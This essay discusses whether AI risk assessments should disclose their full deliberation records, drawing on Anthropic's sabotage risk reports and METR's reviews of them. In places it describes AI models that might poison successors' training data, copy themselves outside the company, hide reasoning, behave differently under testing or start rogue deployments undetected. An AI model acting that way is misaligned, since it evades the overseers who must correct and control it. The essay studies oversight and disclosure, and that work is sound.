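# Should AI risk assessments publish their full deliberation record or only their conclusions?

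## What the record of an AI risk assessment contains and how it can be disclosed

An AI risk assessment is a judgement about whether an AI system could cause serious harm and whether its safeguards are good enough. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems make these assessments before they release a model, and sometimes before they train one. Government institutes and independent evaluators also make them. Assessors look for large-scale risks, such as a system helping with cyber-attacks or biological weapons, or acting on its own in ways its developers cannot control.

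Assessors also have to decide how much of their reasoning to show. They can publish only the conclusion, such as that a model's risk is low. Or they can publish the full deliberation record, which is everything they produced on the way to that conclusion, including evidence, arguments, reviews, dissents, drafts, minutes and transcripts. Most of the practical options fall between these two.

### The documents and the people who write them

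Much of the evidence comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. Testers might give a model a simulated company network to break into and count how often it succeeds. The score alone does not show whether the model is safe to release, so somebody has to argue from the score to a verdict. One established form for that argument is the safety case, which is already used in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Some AI developers now publish risk reports, which are looser documents that gather the evidence for and against risk from their systems.

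Usually, the developer writes a safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and decision-makers such as the board of directors or a regulator then use it to decide on deployment. Their decision is often a plain "go" or "no go". The system is presumed unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

Buhl and colleagues sketch what such a case might look like for a current model. The developer first sets the objective of keeping the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. It then argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried, and breaks that claim down into "red lines", specific capabilities that the developer must show the model lacks. The supporting file contains the evaluation results and the scripts that produced them, a report from outside testers who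 attacked the system, and the names of the experts who helped to set the red lines. It also records how confident the developer is in each claim. No test measures a probability of one in ten million directly, so the developer has to rely heavily on judgement when deciding whether the evidence meets the objective, and an outsider would most want to inspect that judgement.

Critics of safety cases in older industries complain that they give false assurance, because a good one is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. *Safety Cases*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, presents the method as a way to demonstrate safety to decision-makers, which doesn't settle whether anyone else should see the file.

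### Five layers of the record

The record of an AI risk assessment has five layers. The first is the conclusion. The second is the rationale, meaning the reasons the assessors give after reaching that conclusion, which may differ from the reasons that persuaded them. The third is the evidence and methods, and the fourth is the reviews and dissents. The fifth is the drafts, minutes and transcripts, which show how opinions changed.

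The table uses an invented example to show the differences. In it, a developer requires stricter safeguards before releasing any model able to help an unskilled attacker break into a well-defended company network. A panel of three employees and two outside experts votes four to one that a new model is below this threshold.

| Layer | What the panel's file holds | What a reader could check with it |
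|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | "The model is below the cyber-risk threshold." | Whether the developer then acts in line with the verdict |
| Rationale | Two pages: the model completed 9 of 40 simulated break-ins, and the threshold is 20 | Whether the stated reasons support the verdict |
| Evidence and methods | The 40 tasks, the scripts and logs, and a note that testers stopped each attempt after two hours | Whether the tests could have detected the capability |
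| Reviews and dissents | A reviewer's request for longer attempts; a dissent estimating 18 to 24 successes if each attempt ran for a day | Whether the majority had an answer to the main objection |
| Drafts, minutes and transcripts | A first draft with the words "low confidence"; a first vote of three to two; a remark about the launch date before the second vote | Whether a member changed sides because of evidence or for some other reason |

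Someone who sees only the conclusion cannot tell a score of 9 from a score of 19, or a divided panel from a unanimous one. Later events may not show whether the panel was careful, because if no attack follows, the verdict will look sound even if the panel was lucky.

The rationale helps somewhat, but in this example it omits the two-hour limit, even though every sentence in it is true. A specialist could find the limit by digging through the evidence and methods, while the dissent would make it obvious to any reader. The minutes contain the least about the model and the most about the panel, and they are the easiest layer to misread. For example, the remark about the launch date may have been pressure or just a colleague checking the schedule.

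The drawbacks of release also differ by layer. An attacker might learn something from logs of nine successful break-ins, so the logs are a possible infohazard (true information whose spread can cause or enable harm). The minutes contain little that an attacker could use, and the objection to releasing them is that people will talk differently next time.

### Keeping the record, and four choices about release

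Archiving the deliberation record and releasing it are separate decisions. A developer can publish almost nothing but keep the full record, so that an accident investigator could read it years later or the developer could decide to release more. Those options are lost if the record isn't kept.

The expectation of release affects what people put in the archive. Sweden has had a constitutional right of access to official documents since the eighteenth century, and de Fine Licht and Naurin (2010), in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*, report a complaint that it gives Swedes "the right to examine empty cabinets", because officials learned to settle things by word of mouth. In 1994, a commission investigating Sweden's secret cold-war cooperation with NATO had to go to London for some of the most important papers, which did not exist in Stockholm. After television cameras entered the meetings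 of the European Union's Council of Ministers, one commissioner joked that participants were gaining weight from the long private lunches beforehand. Such lunches can serve as pre-meetings, unrecorded discussions that people hold so that the recorded meeting shows agreement. These anecdotes don't measure how much discussion moved out of the record, but they are a reason not to assume that the archive is unaffected by the prospect of release.

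Releasing a record involves four choices. The first is which layer to release, and whether to release it whole or with redactions, where marked passages are removed first. The second is the audience, which can be the public, a regulator, or a vetted reviewer (an outsider who reads confidential material under agreed terms and publishes an opinion on it). The third is timing, because a developer can publish the record with the verdict or a fixed time after the decision, which is called delayed release. The fourth is attribution, or whether to name the person who said or wrote each part.

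Developers can combine these choices instead of publishing everything or nothing. The hypothetical developer could publish the rationale and an unsigned dissent on the day of the verdict, give the task logs to a vetted reviewer, let the regulator read the minutes with names, and open those minutes to everyone after ten years.

Anonymity offers limited protection on a small panel. If the names of a panel's five members are public, an unsigned dissent has only five possible authors, and colleagues may recognise the argument. Delaying disclosure also has limits. In a 2013 report on how politicians negotiate, a task force of the American Political Science Association observed that negotiators may need a promise of secrecy for at least the rest of their political careers, since otherwise they will behave in a closed meeting as they would in an open one. For mid-career AI experts, that reasoning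 would delay disclosure by decades, until long after an assessment of a particular model had any practical use.

### The case for shielding the deliberation

In *Output Transparency vs. Input Transparency*, Sunstein (2016), a Harvard law professor who once headed the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, distinguishes a government's outputs from its inputs. Outputs include regulations, findings about air and water, cost-benefit analyses, and assessments of risks such as smoking. Inputs are who inside government said what to whom, when and why. Sunstein wants governments to disclose far more of their outputs, even when nobody has asked for them, because people can use the information and because publication can improve an institution's performance. He is cautious about disclosing inputs because it can do little good and considerable harm.

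The main drawback of disclosing deliberations is a chilling effect, in which people say or write less, or are less frank, because others may later read it. Sunstein (2014), in *When government is too open, it can't work well*, argued that accountability should not require executive officials to reveal their internal debates, just as it does not require senators or judges to, though he allowed that agencies may have claimed the legal exemption for such debates too often. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Cass Sunstein*, a hostile reply, quotes his view that officials would be less candid even if release came after 25 years. Congress limited the exemption to 25 years anyway in 2016. Under the older rule, the CIA persuaded a court that it could withhold a 30-year-old internal history of the Bay of Pigs invasion as "predecisional", according to Unredacted's *Against Transparency* (2016).

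Sunstein's argument does not support a developer that publishes only a verdict. He counts risk assessments and the analysis behind them as outputs, so his caution applies mainly to the fifth layer and to names. The middle of the record is harder to classify. Cato Institute's *Transparency & Its Discontents* objects that data a government collects are an output until an official uses them to decide how to regulate, when they become an input, and that officials would apply the distinction in their own favour. The 40 test results in the example fit both descriptions. So does the dissent, which is both analysis and evidence of who disagreed with whom, though it looks much more like an output with the name removed.

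The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes transparency in rationale, which means making the reasons for a decision public, from transparency in process, which means making public how people reached it. In *Negotiation in the Crisis of Democracy*, she argues for transparency in rationale without transparency in process where negotiation matters, because privacy lets opponents make tentative offers without the press reporting them as surrender. She requires that corruption be low, that citizens agree to the privacy, that the relevant interests be fairly represented in the negotiations, and that the negotiators publish the larger rationale afterwards.

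The chapter on negotiation from the American Political Science Association's 2013 task force, by Warren, Mansbridge and colleagues, gathers the evidence for negotiating in private. The political theorist Simone Chambers also worked on it. A study of the Swiss parliament found far more signs of members listening to one another in closed sessions than in public ones. American senators blamed the opening of committee meetings in the 1970s for a loss of give and take, and one said that "nobody wants to admit in public that he was wrong." The task force called the evidence seemingly "incontrovertible".

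That evidence concerns people who bargain over interests. They can fairly settle a budget by splitting the difference, but that is a poor way for a risk panel to decide whether a model can break into a network. The point about changing one's mind still applies, because an expert who has taken a position on the record may defend it longer than the evidence warrants. Mansbridge's conditions are also hard for a company to meet. In the example, three of the five panel members draw a salary from the firm whose product they are judging, and the people whose networks might be attacked have no seat. A developer acting alone can publish a rationale and choose a broader panel, but it cannot supply public consent.

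The American Political Science Association task force says that a published rationale need not reproduce the reasons that moved the negotiators, as long as it gives the best reasons for and against the result. That may be enough for a statute, since voters can judge the law on its merits. It is less adequate for a risk assessment, because readers often cannot test the model themselves and must trust that the panel followed the evidence. The task force admits that a rationale may not be genuine, and that access to the process is often the only way to find out.

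In a 2004 article on deliberation behind closed doors, Chambers warned that arguments made in public may become "shallow, poorly reasoned". Her later *Rhetoric and the Public Sphere* calls this rhetoric "plebiscitary" and describes it as speech meant to win over as many people as possible with as little objection as possible. Its opposite is Socratic questioning, in which a demand for reasons exposes weak arguments and makes speakers revise claims they cannot defend.

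It would be wrong to cite her in support of secrecy. Pitseys's *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity* quotes the 2004 article, in which she says that people can check in private, by a thought experiment, whether a policy serves the public interest, but often cannot check in private whether it rests on the best possible reasons. She also held that the more closed a debate on a fundamental question is, the more important it is to include every point of view. Five colleagues may question each other gently, but putting a thousand pages on a website does not provide Socratic questioning either, because nobody has to answer readers' questions. On her reasoning, a vetted reviewer who can question the panel and publish the answers may do more good than a mass release.

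Others who favour closed discussion also attach conditions to it. Bull's *Rationalizing Transparency Laws* covers government agencies and their advisory committees, which resemble an AI risk panel more closely than a legislature does. He would give them "breathing room" before a decision and make the results fully public, and he argues that compulsory openness at that stage pushes decisions into back channels. *Secret Government* (2021) defends closed deliberation among legislators, but only with outside accountability mechanisms and a particular way of selecting the participants.

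### The case for opening it

The most practical argument for openness is that outsiders find mistakes. Buhl and colleagues expect that writing out an explicit argument will help developers and third parties spot shortcomings in a risk assessment. In the example, anyone who knew about the two-hour limit could ask what happens after three hours. This argument supports releasing the rationale, methods and dissent to people able to judge them, but gives less reason to release a transcript. It also assumes that competent people will read the material.

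Accountability calls for disclosing more of the record. Economists treat the public as a principal and those who act for it as agents, who know more than the public and may serve themselves. De Fine Licht and Naurin point out that, in this model, a rational principal can always dismiss an agent's rationale as cheap talk. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, are similarly suspicious of secrecy about algorithms. Decision-makers often justify it by citing trade secrets or the danger that people will game the system, and these justifications can mask self-serving behaviour. A developer with a launch date has an obvious motive to interpret a borderline result favourably.

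Publicity may also change the arguments people make in the room, because nobody can publicly defend a proposal on the ground that it benefits them. The political theorist Jon Elster called this effect "the civilizing force of hypocrisy." If the transcript were due for release, the hypothetical panel member would probably not have mentioned the launch date. The transcript would then no longer help readers judge whether publicity had also changed that member's vote.

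Much also depends on who controls the release. De Fine Licht and Naurin distinguish information that the agent releases from information that reaches the public through a third party, such as a reporter or whistle-blower. An agent that prepares its own disclosure can make itself look better than it is. De Fine Licht and Naurin cite research in which a free press did more to curb corruption than freedom-of-information laws and other rules that leave implementation to the agent. AI developers have unusual control over what they release. Pozen and Schudson (2018) note in *Introduction* that the United States Freedom of Information Act covers only executive agencies, so a citizen cannot use it to demand a private company's minutes.

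Publishing the full record would also help assessors elsewhere learn from the tests that the panel tried and dropped, which a polished rationale normally omits. Methods for AI safety cases are at an early stage, and Buhl and colleagues urge developers to share lessons with one another. Assessors would not need to know who proposed the tests, so releasing the record without names or after a delay would lose little of this benefit.

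John Stuart Mill, whom Pitseys quotes, offered an older defence of preserving dissent. He thought that silencing an opinion harms those who reject it even more than those who hold it, because those who reject it lose the chance to correct themselves if it is right and the clearer view of the truth that comes from answering it if it is wrong. Publishing the dissent with a reply would leave the four-to-one verdict either weaker or better supported. After an accident, however, the one dissent that foresaw it will look prophetic, and later readers can judge how much weight such warnings deserve only if the archive also holds the dissents that proved mistaken.

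Much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers can investigate. They can test whether experts hold back when they expect readers, and whether delayed publication or anonymity reduces the effect. They can also study whether outsiders find errors that the panel missed, how much discussion moves to unrecorded conversations, and whether openness affects public confidence. In one experiment that the American Political Science Association task force describes, opening the process did not increase legitimacy significantly more than carefully explaining the reasons afterwards. That result concerns how acceptable people found the procedure, not whether the decisions were better.

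Even perfect data would not settle the whole dispute. Pitseys advised negotiators during the Belgian constitutional talks of 2010 and 2011, and he accepts that they could not have reached agreement in public. He still defends publicity, arguing that nobody has proved open discussion does more damage than closed discussion, and that the parties in the room have no right to judge that anyway. A developer that withholds its minutes to protect candour is asking outsiders to accept its own estimate of how much candour matters. Pozen and Schudson co-edited a volume on freedom of information but disagree about whether the American law has improved democracy. Schudson thinks it probably has, while Pozen has grown sceptical.

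## Published AI risk reports and the outsiders who read the unredacted versions

The fullest public AI risk reports are a series that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released between October 2025 and August 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, was a vetted reviewer for several of them.

### The pilot report of October 2025

The pilot report dealt with sabotage, which Anthropic defined as a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A model might, for example, poison the training data of its successors or copy itself to computers outside the company. Anthropic examined nine such routes and concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It supported this conclusion with three general claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at long, complex tasks,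 that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it probably had no dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic published the verdict, the argument, much of the evidence and two reviews, one by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team and one by METR. The team that wrote the report did not accept every criticism, and Anthropic published without waiting for agreement, so readers could see both sides of some disputes. Of the five layers of the record, only the one made up of drafts, minutes and transcripts stayed wholly private.

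Anthropic (2025) said it removed passages from the public version that could help people misuse the models, or that would expose commercial secrets without a matching benefit to the public. The stress-testing team, other technical employees and METR could read these passages. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the deleted passages covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far some internal research had progressed. Anthropic marked each deletion where it occurred, and METR publicly confirmed this so that readers could be fairly sure the rest of the text was intact.

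METR judged the redactions on four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the deletions weighed the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any deleted text bore on a point where METR disagreed with the report.

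Whether a deletion is material matters most to an outside reader, because a developer can have a good reason to delete the one fact the reader needs. In the invented example of the cyber-risk panel, the developer could defend deleting the two-hour limit because it would be useful to attackers. Readers would learn that the verdict depended on that limit only if someone tested whether the deletion was material.

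The reviewers found the pilot's redactions justified on balance and considered only one group of them material. Anthropic's case relied partly on the claim that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than earlier models, and the evidence for this was confidential. METR recommended that the public version at least summarise it. Anthropic then added that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms as well as more computation. Readers still don't know the number, and METR could not directly verify it.

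METR also saw material that was never in the report, including samples from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour and the internal evidence that Opus 4 was below one of the company's autonomy thresholds. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability. METR published the list but could not publish the answers. To check the answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen what Anthropic had written. By the time of publication, it had completed one interview and found no substantial inconsistencies.

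METR's follow-up questions caught an error. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for what it writes may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The mistake came from miscommunication inside the company. A member of the public could not have found it, because the wrong answer was in a private questionnaire. This supports the suggestion, drawn from Chambers's work, that a reviewer who can question the assessors may achieve more than a mass release of documents.

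METR agreed with the verdict but only "mostly" agreed with two of the three general claims. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down, so the report's evaluations would miss it. METR thought this was unlikely.

The published review listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 and 6 in an earlier version. Anthropic had addressed many of the original issues by revising the report or answering privately. Readers of the pilot review see only these totals, so they cannot tell whether Anthropic addressed a particular issue with new evidence or new wording.

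### Claude Opus 4.6: two versions of one review

METR handled this better the next time. In February 2026, Anthropic sent it a draft sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and revised the draft after seeing METR's objections. METR published a review of each version and recommends the earlier review to readers because it covers Anthropic's original draft (METR, 2026).

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a revised draft of Anthropic's report. An appendix describes the differences from METR's review of the earlier draft as "mostly subtractive" and reprints every issue that METR dropped, two of them significant. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic's argument about how dangerous goals might arise considered mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, although other stages of training could plausibly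 produce such goals too. METR dropped this objection in its review of the revised draft and raised its rating for the claim from "mostly agree" to "agree". Anyone can compare the two reviews and judge whether the revision justified the higher rating. The published objections are METR's own words, so publishing them doesn't compromise the privacy of Anthropic's employees.

In both versions, METR accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible. It stayed "uncertain" about one of the four main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR thought Anthropic had not done enough to investigate whether the model might behave differently when it recognises a test.

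The report had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety, and METR checked these labels against the hidden text. It found that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public-safety label should also have mentioned operational security. METR concluded that publishing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without adding much to public understanding of the risk, though it thought the company could release part of one passage with little harm. The corrections to the labels were small, but readers who cannot see the hidden text have only the labels to explain why it was removed.

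Checking redactions covers only what a developer deletes from a document, not what the developer left out from the start. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions in private, and METR did not assess whether that information belonged in the public report. In one case, Anthropic had reported that a test failed to bring out the model's full ability to misbehave rarely enough to escape notice, but had given no score. METR wanted one, Anthropic replied that it was low, and METR withdrew the objection, marking it as resolved by private correspondence.

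Anthropic also told METR that another sabotage experiment had methodological problems, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than the published figure. This made METR slightly less worried about the result, but slightly more likely to expect undiscovered mistakes in the other experiments. The public learned of the problem only because METR mentioned it.

METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That kind of evidence does not exist before a model's release.

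Anthropic (2026) later reported that, while assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found test runs with internet access that its earlier search had missed. They included a cybersecurity incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Neither party had known about the incident, which happened before METR's review began, although METR had warned that there might be more misbehaviour that nobody had detected. Even a reviewer with the whole file depends on what the developer has noticed, but here preparing material for an outsider led the developer to look again.

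A confidentiality agreement let Anthropic examine METR's text before publication. This led to no changes in the pilot review, but this time METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how training had changed between models. Anthropic also had a general veto over the review, but it let METR announce from the start that a review was under way, so people would have noticed the missing review if Anthropic had used the veto. METR wants future agreements to let a company request redactions but not block publication.

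### One staff survey at five levels of access

Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability had become too easy to show whether Opus 4.6 was below the company's threshold for automating research, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Readers who could see more of the record could learn more about the answers.

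| Part of the record | Who could read it | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report | Public | None of the 16 thought the model could do it |
| System card (the document on testing that accompanies a model's release) | Public | Three first answered that it was likely and two that it was already possible; after Anthropic followed up, it counted all five as negative |
| Survey form | METR, which described it publicly | The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50% |
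| Correspondence about the follow-up | METR, which described it publicly | One of the five never directly answered the question |
| Messages between Anthropic and the five | Anthropic; METR received summaries | Whether the employees changed their minds because of an argument, a misunderstanding or pressure |

The design of the survey form matters more than the number of answers. An employee who saw a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have had to tick "unlikely", so 16 such answers would not show that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommends adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage. It also points out that the form described the survey as a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

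Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk. It said that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. That may be true, but some of the other 11 may also have misread the question, and correcting only the answers that implied a higher risk biases the survey towards lower risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it noted that it had seen only summaries. The messages themselves, which belong to the fifth layer, are the only part of the record that could show whether it had.

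Anthropic's broader Risk Report of February 2026 relied even more on the survey to argue that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish it, and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

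Someone who read only the conclusion would therefore have believed something METR also believed, without knowing that the argument for it was weak. This matters for the next model, because a developer that reuses the survey on a more capable system could get the same reassuring answer.

METR again wrote two reviews. In the original, it objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR dropped this objection from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. It promised to publish again if the final wording materially changed its opinion.

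METR had no redactions to judge in the section on automated research, but it found that the section relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal test suites and the survey itself. Readers could therefore mistake the section for a complete account. The contents list of the same Anthropic Risk Report includes an entry reading "[Appendix redacted]", so readers at least know that something is missing there.

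External review also took time. METR started work on 6 March and published on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next full Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had raised the rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Without this explanation, the new rating would have suggested that Anthropic's own arguments now pointed to a higher risk.

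Anthropic also retroactively raised a risk rating from its February report from "very low" to "low". The report had not covered the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. For eleven months, conversations on those platforms had run without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. A later review of flagged transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse. Because the February reasoning was public, readers can see that the error came from omitting these platforms rather than from misjudging a test.

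The report included a review by an instance of one of Anthropic's own models, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave it access to internal documents, code and chat channels, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model took 24 minutes to complete the review. It began by noting the conflict of interest in a Claude model assessing a report on Claude models, and called the section candid and largely faithful. It also made criticisms, which Anthropic published and accepted as fair. It said that part of the report was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about the model's alignment when it could have published an abstract version.

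The same review disclosed that the decision to raise the risk rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Developers seldom reveal this much of the fifth layer. Readers still don't learn how many people opposed the change or why, so they can do little with the information except be less confident in the published rating.

An AI reviewer can search far more internal material than a small human panel, and this one found things worth publishing. But it cannot replace an outside reviewer when the company built it, chose its task and decided whether to publish the result. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review of these reports but had not done so. As a result, nobody independent has applied METR's four criteria to the redacted incident, and the public has no outside opinion on whether it was material.

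The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these periodic reports but changed his mind (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic had disclosed several embarrassing failures that it did not have to reveal, including that it had again trained models on data it meant to exclude. He was moderately reassured, assuming the company was not leaving out the worst. He could not check this, because Anthropic described the failures as a representative sample and one incident remained hidden.

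Being this open about failures can also make a company look worse than competitors that disclose less, if readers judge developers by the number of failures they admit. The Next Web observed that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

### Four companies in one report

OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish test results and verdicts in the cards that accompany their major models, and they set out general rules in their safety frameworks. These documents mainly describe the model and are a poor source on who inside the company disagreed with a decision to release it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that would improve such documents, starting with tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Developers would disclose what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results informed their decisions. This would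 strengthen the published evidence and methods and show how scores led to decisions, which a table of results alone leaves out.

METR got a closer look at several companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used them and the pace of progress. METR made its own assessment this time, rather than criticising a case the developer had written, as it had in the Anthropic reviews. It assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

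METR concluded that in February and March 2026 such agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against efforts to detect and stop it.

METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which confidential information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the final text, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

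Any of the companies could also leave the exercise without public notice any time before approving the use of its confidential information. They could redact or anonymise any confidential information about them, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

The right to leave silently affects what readers can infer from the list of participants. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise and two have a serious problem. If half of the companies with a problem leave, and a tenth of the others do, then on average about eight remain, including one with a problem. The share with a problem falls from 20% to about 12%, although no company has fixed its problem. More than half of the companies that left would have a serious problem, so their names would be informative, but the agreement keeps them secret. These numbers are invented,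 and there is no sign that any company left METR's pilot, but readers would see the same four names if one had.

Announcing the participants at the start, as Anthropic let METR do with the Opus 4.6 review, would have removed much of this difficulty, because a later absence would have been visible. But some companies might then have refused to join. For a first attempt, METR may have been right to accept weaker terms in return for access to four large developers, though that justification weakens once participation becomes normal.

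When a report attributes a bad practice to one of four companies without naming it, readers can only suspect all four. Customers and regulators cannot press the right company to change, and the three that behaved better get no credit. The information still helps readers judge how the industry as a whole is doing, which was the report's main purpose.

Readers also depend on METR's judgement of what was important. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. It acknowledges that the companies removed, without any note in the text, a number of interesting details that supported its main claims. A detail that is unimportant to the question of rogue deployments can still matter to a reader with another question, such as whether a particular company keeps its promises.

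METR openly acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies influenced the design of the pilot and how hard it resisted particular redactions. It said it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The companies have more leverage because they can manage without METR, which cannot do this work without their access.

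All of these terms tend to make the report milder, so its alarming statements deserve more trust than its reassuring ones. The finding that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment was published even though any company could have withdrawn its evidence. The finding that agents could not make such a deployment highly robust deserves less trust, because companies would have most wanted to remove details that contradicted it. METR's statement about redactions is the main safeguard against such removals.

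### Risk reports and the burden of proof

Anthropic called its pilot a risk report to make clear that it was describing the existing level of risk rather than arguing that the risk met a level set in advance, as a safety case does. In a safety case, the developer has the burden of proof.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued for risk reports over safety cases. One advantage is that a developer can write an honest risk report even if the evidence is weak or the risk is substantial, whereas a team asked to produce a convincing safety case has a reason to play down anything that undermines it. This matters most if companies are likely to go ahead anyway, because a failed safety case may then never be published, while a risk report could still warn people.

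The objection to risk reports is that they are too lenient on developers. Under a safety case, a system cannot be released if the evidence is inadequate. METR's review of the section on automated research found that the published evidence did not establish the conclusion. A safety case that relied on that evidence alone would have failed, but in a risk report the same finding was only a criticism of a model already on sale.

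A defender of risk reports can reply that the burden of proof has force only if somebody enforces it. Without a regulator or board willing to say no, a developer can call its document a safety case, declare the standard met and carry on. An accurate account of the risk at least gives outsiders grounds to demand that the developer stop. This reply is persuasive for companies that nobody can currently restrain, but it gives no reason to prefer risk reports where a regulator can refuse permission. A regulator could also combine the two forms by requiring a full risk report and still placing the burden of proof on the developer.

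Risk reports need clearer verdicts. thezvi doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, and describes the overall rating as a matter of impression. When Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August, readers could not tell whether its risk estimate had doubled or risen a hundredfold. By contrast, the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch starts from a numerical limit, so two people can at least tell whether they disagree about it.

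Thresholds can also change. The August report narrowed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, according to The Next Web. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote that its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but a reader who saw only "below the threshold" in two successive reports would not know about it. Keeping old versions public is an easy way to let readers see such changes.

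### What makes an opinion on confidential material credible

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes making confidential access a regular part of oversight. Auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims against non-public information and publish their conclusions, while the underlying material stayed secret. The proposal defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification meant to withstand deception by the company. Publishing the level would help readers understand what kinds of failure the auditor could have caught.

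Publishing a redacted report and letting an outside auditor read the full version protects trade secrets and dangerous details, but the public has to trust the auditor instead of the developer. An auditor's approval is informative only if the auditor would have withheld it from a developer that did not deserve it. There is some reason to trust METR in this way, because it has written publicly that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate. An auditor that had approved every report would be harder to assess, since its clients might all be careful or it might be lenient.

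Developers' money and control are the obvious threats to an outside reviewer's independence. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks from AI, has published rules for its own work. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment, but it never accepts funding that depends on the result, and each public report discloses whether it received any funding. It does not let AI developers control its research. It names the model configurations it could access and says publicly when its access was too limited for an adequate assessment.

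These rules leave open who chooses the assessor. A company with a serious problem has the strongest reason to look for a sympathetic assessor, or to avoid having one at all. Anthropic, for example, let outsiders test a near-final version of Claude Mythos 5.1 for some risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks. If a regulator or an independent trust chose the assessor, the company would have less opportunity to pick the risks on which it expects to do well.

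An auditor must also be able to check what the company tells it. METR acknowledged in its reviews that its checks were limited. It had a single employee interview, could not verify the estimates of computing effort it was given, and relied on summaries of the follow-up messages about the survey. These checks were enough to catch honest mistakes, such as the wrong answer about training pressure. They would probably not catch a company that set out to deceive its reviewer, so the right to read original records and question staff without their managers matters more as the stakes rise.

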